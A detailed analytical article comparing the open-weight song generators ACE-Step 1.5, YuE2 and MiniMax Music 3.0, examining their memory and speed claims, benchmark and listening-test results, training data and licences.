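ACE advertises that ACE-Step 1.5 uses less than 4 GB of VRAM and generates a song in less than 2 seconds on an A100 or less than 10 seconds on an RTX 3090, but these figures do not all come from the same configuration.

The weights of the standard diffusion model take up about 4.7 GB at 16 bits, according to the project page, so they do not fit into 4 GB. Storing them at 8 bits would reduce them to about 2.4 GB. The model also needs a text encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, which adds 0.6 GB at 8 bits unless the 4.7 GB already includes it, and the software needs some working space. Fitting everything into 4 GB would be tight but possible, especially with offloading, which means loading and unloading parts of the model as needed. DiffSynth-Studio's *ACE-Step*, a guide to running the model in another program, gives a minimum of 3 GB with offloading.

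So the memory claim holds up, but there is no room for the planner. Gong and colleagues recommend the following set-ups:

| VRAM | Diffusion model | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 GB | Standard turbo at 8 bits, with offloading | None |
| 6–8 GB | Standard turbo | 0.6 billion |
| 8–16 GB | Standard turbo or fine-tuned | 0.6 or 1.7 billion |
| 16–20 GB | Standard fine-tuned, or XL turbo with offloading | 1.7 billion |
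| 20–24 GB | XL turbo or fine-tuned | 1.7 billion |
| 24 GB or more | XL fine-tuned | 4 billion |

On the smallest graphics cards, users have to write the lyrics and detailed descriptions that the planner would otherwise write, or have another language model write them. ACE could also call the planned version "lightweight" if it fits on small cards only without a planner, so a buyer would need to check which parts fit into the advertised memory.

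The speed figures appear to be for the turbo model on cards with plenty of memory, such as the RTX 3090, which has 24 GB. The technical report gives about one second for a four-minute song on an A100 with 8 steps. The project page gives 0.5 to 10 seconds on the same card, depending on the number of steps and whether the planner is used. At 10 seconds, ACE-Step 1.5 would be only about three times as fast as ACEx, ACE's in-house model, instead of at least fifteen times.

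In April 2026, ACE added the XL models, which double the diffusion transformer to about 4 billion parameters and leave the planners unchanged. Their 12 GB minimum assumes both 8-bit weights and offloading. ACE-Step's model card lists the weights as 18.8 GB at 16 bits, while the project page lists about 9 GB. The 18.8 GB figure is almost certainly the size at 32 bits, the format of the published file. At four bytes per value, 18.8 GB holds 4.7 billion values, which would take 9.4 GB at two bytes each.

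ACE promises higher audio quality from the XL models but does not appear to have published scores for them. It rates the quality of the standard base model "medium" and the XL version "high", while the fine-tuned model goes from "high" to "very high". Both turbo models are rated "very high", so someone whose graphics card has limited memory may lose little by using the standard one. Still, Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the need to fit on consumer hardware limits what ACE-Step 1.5 can do. Their goals for larger models are better sound, more styles and languages, and closer alignment with the lyrics.

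### Scores from software and from listeners

ACE claims that ACE-Step 1.5 beats most commercial models on common measures of quality. Gong and colleagues tested 11 models on Chinese and English prompts covering 20 musical styles. They used the 1.7-billion-parameter planner with the distilled diffusion model, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The project page recommends that planner for graphics cards with at least 12 GB of memory, so the scores do not measure performance on a 4 GB card.

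The table gives the average of the five SongEval scores, each on a scale of 1 to 5, and two measures of how well the song follows the requested style and lyrics. HeartMuLa is another open song model, and YuE is the predecessor of YuE2.

| Model | SongEval average | Style match | Lyric match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 4.67 | 39.1 | 26.3 |
| Suno v5 | 4.65 | 46.8 | 34.2 |
| HeartMuLa | 4.58 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
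| Suno v4.5 | 4.56 | 40.5 | 32.7 |
| MiniMax Music 2.0 | 4.52 | 43.1 | 29.5 |
| First ACE-Step | 3.81 | 28.5 | 0.9 |
| YuE | 2.85 | 26.8 | −4.6 |

ACE-Step 1.5 scores much better than the first ACE-Step on every measure. It leads Suno v5 by 0.02 points on SongEval, but Suno v5 is well ahead on style and lyrics. ACE's own software produced the style and lyric scores, and the company used similar software to select its training data. Any unfair advantage from this should have gone to ACE-Step 1.5, so Suno's lead on those scores is more convincing.

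On Audiobox, an automatic evaluation tool from Meta, ACE-Step 1.5 scored 8.09 for usefulness, the highest of the 11 models, and ranked second for production quality. It scored 7.42 for enjoyment, lower than all five commercial models.

SongEval also scores songs automatically. To build it, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 2,399 songs, most of them from five generators: Suno, Udio, Mureka, YuE and DiffRhythm. Sixteen people with musical training rated the songs, with four people rating each one, for coherence, memorability, natural phrasing, clear structure and overall musicality. The researchers then trained networks to predict the ratings from the audio. On songs kept out of training, one network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with the human ratings. Audiobox's four scores had correlations between 0.41 and 0.66.

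That is impressive, but SongEval is still not precise enough to separate two strong models. When Yao and colleagues compared its average scores for groups of songs with human averages, the typical error was about 0.3 points, more than ten times ACE's lead over Suno v5. Some of that error would affect both models equally and cancel out, but hardly all of it. SongEval also learned from songs made by generators available by May 2025. Few of those songs can have been as good as Suno v5's, and SongEval is least reliable where it had the fewest training examples.

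*MuseCritic* (2026) includes a harder test, using pairs of songs from the public voting site Music Arena made by generators that were new to SongEval. SongEval gave the higher score to the song listeners preferred in 70.8% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Three other automatic evaluators reached just over 71%. Listeners often disagree, so even a perfect evaluator would score well below 100%. But these evaluators still pick the wrong song in about three pairs in ten, so they can't replace a listening test when the models are this close.

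A developer can also train a model to score well with an automatic evaluator. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) describes experiments that used automatic rewards to improve the first ACE-Step, followed by a listening test because automatic evaluators "can be gamed". There is no sign that ACE trained ACE-Step 1.5 on SongEval scores.

In blind comparisons of songs made from the same prompts and lyrics, listeners ranked ACE-Step 1.5 between Suno v4.5 and Suno v5. ACE-Step 1.5 narrowly beat Suno v5 on SongEval, but the listeners' ranking should count for more. The technical report does not give the number of listeners, the votes or the scores. StepFun, a co-developer, ran the test, but it had little reason to understate its own model's rank.

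*SongCraft* (2026), a paper by the makers of a rival model, reports weaker results for ACE-Step. In its listening test, ACE-Step scored between 2.9 and 3.9 out of 5 on six qualities, while the rival model averaged 4.4. The results table gives no version number for ACE-Step, so the test may have used the first version. The comparison may also favor the rival model, because developers tend to know how to get the best results from their own system. No ACE-Step model was on Artificial Analysis's list for songs with vocals in early November 2026, so no blind ranking shows how far ACE's open models are behind ACE Music v1.

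### What ACE published, and under which licence

For ACE-Step 1.5, ACE published the weights of three standard diffusion models, three XL models and three planners, along with the code to run them. It also released tools and instructions for fine-tuning. It does not appear to have published the training data or the original training code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch.

ACE-Step 1.5 has an MIT licence, a short and very permissive open-source licence. The official code repository includes an MIT licence file, and Gong and colleagues put an MIT label on the download page for the weights. ComfyUI Wiki's *ACE-Step* lists version 1.5 under Apache 2.0, the first model's licence. The mix-up has few practical consequences because both licences allow commercial use and modification, though Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights.

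ACE's licensing documents are less clear than its intentions. A developer adapting the model for Apple computers pointed this out in *Please add a LICENSE file to the weights repo*, a request on Hugging Face. The MIT text covers software and its documentation, and the separate repository for the weights had a licence label but no licence file. Two code files there still had Apache 2.0 notices, which may have added to the confusion elsewhere. A lawyer at a cautious company might want this cleared up, but ACE also advertises the model as ready for commercial use, so it would struggle to argue that it never meant to license the weights.

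The project page encourages users to check that their songs are original, disclose the use of AI and get permission before adapting protected material. It also states that by using ACE-Step, they agree to uphold principles of responsible use. The MIT licence does not require any of this.

The same developer raised a less obvious problem with the training data. ACE had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro describe 5 million audio samples, then used the descriptions to train its own labelling models, built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. The larger version of Qwen2.5-Omni has an Apache 2.0 licence. The smaller version has a research licence that prohibits commercial use and requires attribution for models trained on its outputs. Gong and colleagues do not say which version they used.

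Those labelling models then generated descriptions for all 27 million samples, which covered more than 2,000 styles and over 50 languages. The first ACE-Step's 1.8 million pieces averaged about 3.3 minutes. If the new samples were whole songs of the same average length, they would total about 1.5 million hours. The number of distinct songs is probably lower than 27 million, however, because the training data included about 6 million separate vocal or instrumental tracks extracted from full recordings.

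ACE describes the sources in one line on the XL model card: licensed music, royalty-free or public-domain music, and synthetic recordings made from MIDI files, which store notes rather than sound. The 2025 paper gave no origin for its recordings. ACE calls the datasets "legally compliant", but outsiders cannot check this because ACE does not name the companies that licensed music to it or give the share of each source. The model card's description would fit a collection made up almost entirely of synthetic recordings or almost entirely of commercial ones.

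### Who uses the models, and why ACE gives them away

The code repository for ACE-Step 1.5 had about 9,000 GitHub stars on 13 April 2026, according to Star History's *ace-step/ACE-Step-1.5*. Stars are public bookmarks, so they measure attention better than use. The XL base model, which needs an expensive graphics card and is not the default, had 1,640 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. Volunteers had already made two quantized and four fine-tuned versions of it.

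*MADlibs* (2026), a November study of how varied AI-generated music is, includes ACE-Step as one of the most widely used open music models of the past few years. In February, AMD (2026) promoted ACE-Step 1.5 as a way to make songs on AMD processors and graphics cards through ComfyUI. The model also has ready-made packages for Windows and Mac, and a plug-in that runs it inside professional music software.

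Musicians can adapt ACE-Step 1.5 with a LoRA, a small add-on that changes how the model behaves while its original weights stay as they are. For a large table of weights *W*, the training produces two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, and the software uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

In the XL model, a square table with 2,560 rows has about 6.6 million weights. With a typical width of 16, *B* and *A* together have about 82,000, or 1.25% as many, which is why a home computer can do the training. ACE says that eight songs and one hour on an RTX 3090 are enough, using 12 GB of memory. ACE had tried the approach on the first ACE-Step, where an add-on trained on rap improved the pronunciation of Chinese lyrics. Reviewers have complained about the Chinese singing of ACE Music v1, so a similar add-on could help the planned version.

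The 2025 paper, which lists the founder Guo Jing as an author, gives the clearest reasons for giving the models away. Gong and colleagues argued that open music models were far behind commercial ones, unlike open models for text and images, and that repeated open releases could narrow the gap. They hoped others would build tools on ACE-Step, as people had on the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that these tools would help musicians without replacing them. Discussing the company's paid software on Product Hunt, Guo similarly described Suno as more of a replacement for human music-making and doubted that one-click generation would ever invent an important new genre. In an Indie Hackers profile, his co-founder Zhao Wenxiao also links openness with control for artists.

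There is also a commercial reason, although the founders do not give it. On the ACE-Step 1.5 project page, ACE twice invites visitors to try its own website instead, describing it as free, faster and more stable, with no graphics card required. Many people who come for the open model will not want to install it, and some of them will become ACE's customers. The authors also thank the project's community for its feedback and shared resources, which are valuable to a company of about 30 people.

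## YuE2, an open model that writes a score before the audio

YuE2 is a song generator that writes a score as text and then performs it, and ACE describes ACE Music v1 the same way. Its makers released the weights in September 2026, and *YuE2* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model works and tests it at length. YuE2 is therefore the best public guide to questions ACE has not answered about its own model, such as how closely the recording follows the score and whether writing a score improves the song.

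### Who made it

The first YuE came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and Multimodal Art Projection (M-A-P), an open research group. *YuE* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a family of models that turn lyrics into songs of up to five minutes. Unlike YuE2, it did not write a score. Ruibin Yuan, who led the project, is now ACE's chief scientist, according to 量子位, which also lists YuE among the projects ACE's team helped build. The paper's title page names only HKUST and M-A-P, so ACE's link to the first YuE may be through Yuan himself.

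ACE's part in YuE2 is clearer. Yuan, Pan and colleagues list ACE Studio among the participating institutions. Yuan, who led the work, gives his affiliations as ACE Studio, HKUST and M-A-P. He and Junyan Jiang, also of ACE Studio, are two of the four people who worked on the model itself. A Joe Guo of ACE Studio, presumably the founder Guo Jing, appears further down the list. StepFun, ACE's partner on ACE-Step, contributed two people. Most of the others have no stated connection to ACE, and both corresponding authors are at HKUST.

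ACE Music v1 and YuE2 share an idea and a chief scientist, and the setting that turns YuE2's score on and off is called "cot", as in ACE's Symbolic CoT. None of this shows that ACE Music v1 runs on YuE2, and neither ACE nor the YuE2 team appears to have said that it does. Expert listeners put YuE2 well behind Suno v6, while ACE Music v1 is at least level with Suno v6 in the Artificial Analysis ranking. If ACE did start from YuE2, it must have improved the model a good deal.

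### From lyrics to a recording

A user gives YuE2 lyrics and a description of the style. The model first writes a score in ABC notation, a compact text format. Lu (2025) shows a Chinese folk tune in several formats. The whole tune takes 12 lines in ABC, while a single note takes several lines in an XML format.

Here is a short example, written for this purpose:

```
X:1
M:4/4
L:1/8
Q:1/4=90
K:C
"C" E2 G2 G2 E2 | "Am" A4 G2 E2 | "F" F2 A2 A2 G2 | "G" G8 |
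```

The header numbers the tune and sets four beats to the bar, the eighth note as the unit of length, a tempo of 90 beats per minute and the key of C. In the last bar, the singer holds the note G for all eight units. The line sounds unfinished over a G chord because listeners expect a C chord to follow in this key. Changing the final `"G"` to `"C"` makes the line sound finished without changing the singer's note, while changing it to `"F#"` makes the held note clash with the chord. For this reason, M-A-P's *YuE2-3B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, advises people who want new chords under an existing melody to check the long notes.

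YuE2's own scores also label the verses and choruses and have separate melody lines for the voice and the instruments. They leave out the drum pattern, the tone of the voice and most of the arrangement, all of which the later stages determine.

In the second stage, the model writes 25 music codes for each second of sound, each chosen from 32,768 possibilities. The four bars above last 10.7 seconds, so they would need about 270 codes. In the third stage, the model turns noise into a compressed version of the whole song, as ACE-Step does, and a decoder turns the result into stereo sound. With *y* for the lyrics and style, *s* for the score, *c* for the codes and *z* for the compressed audio, the process is:

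$$p(s, c, z \mid y) = p(s, c \mid y)\; p(z \mid y, s, c)$$

The first factor covers the score and the codes, which the model generates from left to right, like a language model. The second covers the audio, which depends on everything generated before it. To edit a song, the user changes the score *s*, and the model generates new codes and audio from it.

ACE-Step 1.5 divides this work between a planner and a separate diffusion transformer, while YuE2 uses one network of 28 layers. Each layer has one set of weights for text and codes and another for audio, and the audio side can use the text side's output. For comparison, the team trained two separate models, with about the same combined size as the single network, on the same amount of data. Experts preferred the single network in 53.4% of comparisons and the separate models in 35.6%, with the rest tied.

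Claude's medley suggested that ACE could save memory by leaving out the part that writes scores. In YuE2 that would save almost no memory, because the same weights write both the score and the music codes. A user who supplies a finished score saves some time but still has to load the whole model. If ACE Music v1 has a similar design, ACE will have to make the planned open version lighter in some other way.

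The team also needed scores to train on, since ordinary recordings don't come with any. It built a transcription program, SheetSage2, that listens to a song and writes down the melody, chords, beats and sections. On a measure that penalizes both missed and invented notes, the program scored 82.5 out of 100 for the vocal melodies of 100 pop songs and 67.1 for those of 200 rock songs. YuE2 therefore trained on scores with many mistakes, but it still learned to follow a score closely.

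The training set contained about 346,000 hours of audio, mainly synthetic music and recordings under CC0, a notice that gives up all the owner's rights. A company called Tokenwave.AI licensed most of the synthetic music to the team, but the paper does not explain how Tokenwave made it. If it came from another song generator, any dispute about rights would instead concern the recordings used to train that generator.

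### What the score adds

YuE2 can also skip the score, so the team could compare songs it made from the same prompts with and without one. Experts preferred the song with a score in 49.3% of 211 comparisons and the song without in 34.6%. If each tie counts as half a vote, songs with a score won 57.3% of the time. That is a gain of about 50 Elo points, three times ACE's lead over Suno v6, although the margin of error runs from about 15 to 90. A score with the melody but no chords brought a smaller gain, which could be chance.

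So if ACE leaves the score stage out of the planned version, users could lose the ability to edit, and the songs might also get worse.

Yuan, Pan and colleagues checked how closely the recordings follow the scores by transcribing 384 songs and comparing each transcription with the score YuE2 had written for that song. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.95 for melodies and 0.92 for chords. When they compared each score with a different song made from the same prompt and lyrics, the figures fell to 0.22 and 0.25. The team used its own SheetSage2 for the transcriptions, but music experts checked and corrected them.

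They then edited scores and regenerated the songs, making 3,844 recordings in all. When they changed chords, the recording had the new chord for 79.5% of the edited time. When they changed the melody, 84.2% of the altered notes had the right pitch. Rhythm changes worked least well, at 73.4%. The rest of the song mostly stayed the same. When only the chords changed, the vocal melody's agreement with the score was 93.4%, barely lower than for an unedited song.

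A user who changes one chord can therefore expect to hear the new chord about four times in five. But YuE2 generates the whole song again after every edit, and the tests did not measure whether the same voice sang both versions. That question also remains open for ACE Music v1.

YuE2 also sometimes writes broken scores. No rule forces it to produce valid ABC, and 4 of the 384 scores broke off before the end.

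### Covers and editing by conversation

To make a cover, the user runs SheetSage2 on an existing recording to get a score, obtains the lyrics, and gives both to YuE2 with a new style. YuE2 does not receive the original audio.

The team tried this on 948 songs that were not in the training data. It gave each cover to a program that searches a collection of about 10,500 recordings for other versions of the same song. The program's first match was correct for 71.3% of YuE2's covers, compared with 48.4% for SongEcho, a model made for covers, and only 2.4% for ACE-Step 1.5. The team deliberately chose new styles far from the originals, and other settings might have kept more of the tune in ACE-Step's covers, but the difference is very large. When the team gave YuE2 no score, the figure was 0.3%, so nearly everything that made the songs recognizable to the program came from the score.

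Covers that kept the melody but not the chords scored higher for musicality and for fitting the new style than covers that kept both, and the program still recognised 67.3% of them. M-A-P recommends this setting for covers, since a jazz version of a folk song usually needs jazz chords.

To edit a song by conversation, the user tells a language model what to change. The language model rewrites the score, lyrics or style description, and YuE2 performs the new version. In the team's example, "The Last Train", a researcher and a language model turned a Mandarin pop song into English jazz over nine steps and 14 versions. In one version, they added a saxophone solo built around "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

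The example resembles the medley that ACE's team made with Claude, but it is more informative because the conversation, the scores and some rejected versions are public. The example was still selected, though. The researcher directed the music and picked the final recording by ear, and the team did not measure how often a language model makes a score worse.

### Speed and memory on a home computer

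M-A-P reports that in a test of 32 songs on one RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, YuE2 took an average of 71.04 seconds to make a song of 214.85 seconds, three times faster than real time. YuE2 is much slower than ACE-Step 1.5, which ACE claims takes less than 10 seconds on an older card. One reason is that YuE2 has to generate 25 codes per second of music, one after another, while ACE-Step's planner generates five.

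Judging by M-A-P's timings with and without a score, YuE2 spends roughly 14 of the 71 seconds on the score, 38 on the codes, 15 on removing noise and 4 on decoding. Dropping the score would therefore cut the total time by only about a fifth.

Memory use in this test peaked at 11.18 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). M-A-P's other figure, 14.08 GiB, comes from a separate test with the longest sequence the model can handle.

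The name YuE2-3B suggests 3 billion parameters, which would take up 5.6 GiB at 16 bits. The measured peak is higher partly because the model has about 3.58 billion parameters, which take up 6.7 GiB. The weights of one of the two available decoders add another 0.25 GiB, according to M-A-P's page *YuE2-Vae-legacy*. The remaining 4.2 GiB or so of the peak is working memory.

Part of the working memory is a cache. As the model writes, it stores two lists of numbers for every position in the sequence, so that it does not have to calculate them again for each new code. The published dimensions of the network (28 layers, with 8 groups of 128 numbers in each list, at 2 bytes per number) give the size per position:

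$$2 \times 28 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 114{,}688 \text{ bytes}$$

At the maximum of 24,576 positions, the cache would take up 2.6 GiB, which helps explain why the longest sequences need more memory than an ordinary song.

M-A-P recommends a 24 GB graphics card. Going by its measurements, 16 GB should be enough, and 12 GB would be very tight. A volunteer has published a converted copy, *Yue2-3B GGUF for audio.cpp*, with an 8-bit option that should roughly halve the space the weights take up.

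The first YuE needed far more powerful hardware. According to heise online's *Open source music generator "YuE" creates songs offline from song lyrics*, generating a full song required multiple RTX 4090s, while a single 24 GB card was enough for a verse and a chorus. Its largest version had 7 billion parameters. YuE2 has about half as many and makes much better songs, so a lighter model need not be worse if its developers also improve the design and the data. But ACE will compare its lightweight version with a model from the same year, so it has less room for that kind of progress.

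### WildSongBench and the expert listeners

M-A-P advertises that YuE2 ranks first on WildSongBench, a test the team built from 192 real user requests, about half in Chinese and half in English. The main result is an average of scores for seven qualities, such as melody, mixing and vocals, given by an automatic evaluator called SongBench. YuE2 scored 6.9632, the highest of 17 settings, compared with 6.8721 for Suno v5 and 6.5562 for Suno v6.

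In the winning setting, "best-of-8", YuE2 generates eight songs for each request and software keeps one. The software selects first for high musicality, then for a good match with the request, then for few lyric errors. The other systems had two attempts per request, and the team kept the one with fewer lyric errors.

More attempts help any generator whose results vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two only 0.6. The musicality score used to pick the winner is also a problem. It comes from SongBench and is one of the seven scores in the reported average, so the software in effect chose songs by part of the score they would later receive.

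With two attempts, the same number as the other models, YuE2 scored 6.7316, below Suno v5 and Mureka 9 but the highest of the open models. The paper has no WildSongBench result for a single attempt. The nearest figure comes from the editing test, where unedited songs averaged 6.704 with no selection. Best-of-8 therefore adds about 0.26 points over a single attempt, nearly three times the advertised lead over Suno v5.

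Yuan, Pan and colleagues also ran a blind listening test with 62 paid experts, who had conservatory training or worked in audio AI research. The experts had to hear at least 30 seconds of each song. The table shows their overall preferences between best-of-8 YuE2 and each commercial rival. The remaining votes were ties.

| Rival | Rival's SongBench average | Preferred YuE2 | Preferred the rival |
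|---|---|---|---|
| Mureka 9 | 6.94 | 41.1% | 43.1% |
| Suno v5 | 6.87 | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| Suno v5.5 | 6.72 | 35.9% | 47.5% |
| Suno v4.5 | 6.70 | 57.3% | 30.5% |
| Suno v6 | 6.56 | 31.6% | 59.3% |
| Suno v6 Wild | 6.42 | 39.9% | 45.0% |

Suno v6 did better against YuE2 than any other rival, but SongBench ranks it fifth of the six. Across the whole table, the rank correlation between SongBench's ranking and the results against YuE2 is about −0.4. Six systems are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they give no reason to trust SongBench for comparing leading models.

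Picking from eight songs instead of two also barely changed the expert listeners' votes. With ties split evenly, YuE2's share of votes against the six rivals rose from 48.0% to 48.4%, while its automatic score rose by 0.23 points.

SongBench dates from April 2026, five months before Suno v6, so it cannot have been trained on that model's songs and may undervalue whatever is new about them. M-A-P has seen a similar mismatch with its two decoders. The older one gets higher musicality scores, but the newer one sounds better to people. The team uses the older one for its benchmarks and recommends the newer one to users. To its credit, it also treats the expert votes as its main evidence, even though the other result was more favorable to it.

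The WildSongBench tables also cast doubt on ACE-Step 1.5's narrow lead over Suno v5 in ACE's own tests, where it scored 4.67 to Suno's 4.65 on the automatic evaluator SongEval. On WildSongBench, ACE-Step 1.5 averaged 3.85 on the same evaluator and Suno v5 averaged 4.36. Different prompts and settings could account for some of the drop, but the lead did not hold on a new set of prompts. ACE-Step 1.5 did sing the lyrics slightly more accurately than YuE2, with errors in 7.5% of speech sounds compared with 8.4%.

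### What the licence allows

M-A-P released the weights of YuE2 under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence. Anyone can use, copy, share and modify them if they credit the makers, mention any changes and don't act mainly for commercial gain. A volunteer can therefore publish a smaller version, but a company needs separate permission to put YuE2 into a paid plug-in or sell online access to it. Because the licence restricts commercial use, YuE2 has open weights but is not open source in the strict sense.

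A musician's right to sell a song made with YuE2 is less certain. The licence covers the weights, and a song is not a copy of them. But running the model requires copying the weights onto a computer, and doing that to make something for sale looks like commercial use, so a cautious record label would ask for permission before releasing the song.

The first YuE had no such restriction. M-A-P's *YuE-s1-0.5B*, the page for one of its models, lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The project became less open as it became good enough to compete with paid services, and the paper doesn't explain the change. The restriction might not apply to ACE, because YuE2's owners can license it to a partner on other terms, but no such agreement is public.

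ACE could make the same change, now that it has a leading commercial model to protect. Its website already treats private and commercial use differently. 量子位 reports that anyone can generate up to ten songs a day for free, but has to pay $9.90 a month to download them or use them commercially. A non-commercial licence for the open version would at least forbid commercial users from switching to it to avoid the fee.

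Although YuE2 is better, a start-up today can build a product on ACE-Step 1.5 but not on YuE2. If the planned version came out under the non-commercial CC BY-NC license, hobbyists would hardly be affected, but the start-up would have to stay with ACE-Step 1.5 or negotiate with ACE, however good the new songs were.

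## MiniMax Music 3.0, an open model ranked by the same listeners

MiniMax Music 3.0 is a model whose weights anyone can download, and unlike ACE-Step 1.5 and YuE2, it appears in the blind ranking that ACE Music v1 leads. That makes it the best case for measuring how far an open song model is from Suno when listeners don't know which model made each song.

MiniMax is a Chinese company that also makes language and video models. It put the hosted version of Music 3.0 online on 16 July 2026, according to the release notes in MiniMax's *Models*, and published the weights in August.

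### How it makes a song

A user supplies lyrics and a description of the music. According to MiniMax's announcement, a language model with 8 billion parameters then works through the song at 25 frames per second. For each frame, it chooses one of 16,384 codes to roughly describe the music at that moment. A second language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, adds seven more codes per frame for finer detail. A four-minute song takes 48,000 codes in all, compared with 6,000 in YuE2 and 1,200 in ACE-Step 1.5.

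Even that many codes lose some of the sound, so MiniMax instead builds the recording from the numbers inside the two language models just before they choose each code. These numbers carry more information than the code itself, and they guide a third network, with 2.4 billion parameters, that turns noise into compressed audio. A small decoder then produces the waveform.

The closest thing Music 3.0 has to a score is a "structured caption", a long description in ordinary words of the tempo, key, voice and instruments in each section. MiniMax warns on the model card that the song may not match the requested tempo, key or lyrics exactly. A user can ask for a quieter second verse but has no chord symbols to edit. If ACE keeps the score stage in its planned open version, that version would offer a score, which Music 3.0 lacks.

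MiniMax published the weights, the code to run them and a tool that expands short prompts into structured captions. The model card does not describe the training data.

### What it takes to run

The four networks have about 11.1 billion parameters, which take up 22 GB at 16 bits. MiniMax's model card states that the model fits on a 24 GB graphics card, which leaves little memory to spare. The model card also describes how to run it in 8 GB, by offloading the large language model and copying it to the graphics card one layer at a time.

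MiniMax says its model runs more slowly in 8 GB of memory. The language model takes up 16 GB and has to run once for each of the 6,000 frames in a four-minute song, so the computer would copy about 96,000 GB. By this rough calculation, the copying alone would take more than an hour at 25 GB per second, a good speed for a home computer. ACE-Step 1.5 makes a song in seconds on an 8 GB card. A model that "runs in 8 GB" may therefore take seconds or more than an hour to make a song, and any memory figure that ACE announces without a generation time will be just as ambiguous.

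In its guide to hosting the model, MiniMax (2026) lists only one tested set-up, a single H200, a data-centre card with far more memory than any home card. The test covered only clips of up to 30 seconds, and MiniMax did not publish the peak memory use or the time taken.

Volunteers have already made lighter copies. mlx-community's *MiniMax Music3 6bit* stores most weights with 6 bits and is 11.7 GB, about half the original size. Its makers checked that it loads and produces valid audio, but did not report a listening test. The version in hyung778's *MiniMax Music 3 WebGPU artifacts* runs in a web browser and needs about 8 GiB of storage there. Its latest release has passed a test with only five seconds of music.

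### A licence with a revenue limit

Music 3.0 is released under the MiniMax-Music3 Community License. Companies with less than $20 million in total yearly revenue may use the model commercially for free, and larger ones need written permission from MiniMax, according to *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), a help page from Comfy, the official reseller of MiniMax's paid licences. Comfy also says that the model is not under an Apache 2.0 licence, contrary to a common belief. The licence file mentions Apache 2.0 only because Music 3.0 started from Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba language model released on those terms.

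Commercial products that use the model must prominently display the name "MiniMax-Music3", according to AEmotionStudio's *MiniMax Music 3*, a page for a redistributed copy of the weights. The licence also sets rules on acceptable use and safeguards. It does not have the territorial exclusions in the licence for H3, MiniMax's video model.

Because of the revenue limit, Music 3.0 has open weights but is not strictly open source. This makes little difference to a small company. A start-up could sell a plug-in built on Music 3.0 today, but not one built on YuE2, whose licence is non-commercial. It would need MiniMax's permission only if its revenue passed the limit. ACE would already be over the limit, since its reported revenue of more than $2 million a month comes to more than $24 million a year. A similar licence would suit ACE if it wanted hobbyists and small developers, but not its larger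 competitors, to use the planned open version without asking permission.

### Three votes in ten against Suno

In early November, Artificial Analysis had Suno v6 at 1144 points for songs with vocals and MiniMax Music 3.0 at 1000, the fixed reference point of the scale. Music 3.0's expected share of votes against Suno v6 is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{144/400}} \approx 0.304$$

or about 30%. The margin of error on Suno's score allows anything from 28% to 33%. The gap of 144 points is eight times that margin, so there is no doubt about which model listeners prefer, as there is with ACE's 16-point lead over Suno.

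The same calculation for other models puts the 30% in context. All the scores are from early November except ACE's, which is from mid-November.

| Opponent | Score | Expected share of votes for MiniMax Music 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE Music v1 | 1160 | 28.5% |
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 30.4% |
| Google's Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 42.7% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 47.7% |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 998 | 50.3% |
| Melodia v3 | 964 | 55.2% |

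Music 3.0 is about level with the models of ElevenLabs, a well-funded company that sells access to its music generator. So the ranking places it well behind the two or three best companies but very close to an ordinary commercial service.

The score is also disappointing because it is only 2 points above that of Music 2.6, which came out in April. MiniMax announced "three major upgrades", in following the user's intentions, in arrangement and in sound, but gave no listening test to support them. Artificial Analysis's listening test may be somewhat unfair to the new model, because the prompts it takes from the public have at most 200 characters, too few for the detailed captions that Music 3.0 was designed to follow. But many users write short prompts too.

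Older results give a rough estimate of how many months Music 3.0 is behind Suno. On an Artificial Analysis instrumental ranking from before Suno v6, MiniMax Music 2.6 scored 1063 and Suno v4.5 scored 1065. If Music 3.0 is no better than Music 2.6 and the instrumental result carries over to singing, Music 3.0 is about as good as Suno v4.5, which came out in May 2025. Under these two shaky assumptions, it would have been more than a year behind Suno when MiniMax released the weights.

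YuE2 may be a little closer. In its makers' blind test against Suno v6, it won about 36% of the votes with ties split evenly, equivalent to a gap of roughly 100 points. But that test used different prompts and listeners, and each YuE2 song was selected from eight attempts.

More attempts could also help Music 3.0. The formula behind the ranking extends to choices among several songs, with each song's chance of winning proportional to its model's strength. Suno v6 is about 2.3 times as strong as Music 3.0. If a listener picked a favourite from one Suno song and three Music 3.0 songs, a Music 3.0 song would win with a probability of 3/(3 + 2.3), or about 57%. This optimistically assumes that the three songs differ from each other as much as songs by different models do. Still, it suggests why a musician with a graphics card and time to generate several songs might be content with a model that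 loses most single comparisons.

### Whether the ranked model is the one people can download

All of this assumes that the ranked Music 3.0 is the open model, which MiniMax does not appear to have confirmed. Artificial Analysis probably ranked MiniMax's online service. The service and the open model have nearly the same name and came out about four weeks apart, so they likely share most of their weights, but they differ in at least one capability.

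Ranked models have to write their own lyrics, but the published weights need lyrics supplied as input, according to MiniMax's hosting guide. *Music Generation*, the technical reference for MiniMax's online service, describes an option that writes lyrics from the prompt. The ranked entry must therefore include a lyric writer that the published song model lacks. Anyone who runs the weights at home has to write the lyrics or get them from a language model. Depending on those lyrics, the results could be better or worse than the ranked entry's.

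The audio format also differs, but this is weaker evidence. MiniMax lists 32,000 samples per second for the published model and up to 44,100 for the service, though most adults hear little of what the higher rate adds. The volunteers' 6-bit copy also produces audio at 44,100, so the difference may not come from the weights.

There could be a larger difference in the weights themselves. Comfy's cheaper licence for MiniMax models covers "distilled open-weight model versions", while the more expensive one also includes undistilled weights. MiniMax evidently keeps fuller versions of some models for customers who pay more. Comfy's description covers video, audio and music together, so a fuller Music 3.0 may not exist. If it does, the online service might well run it.

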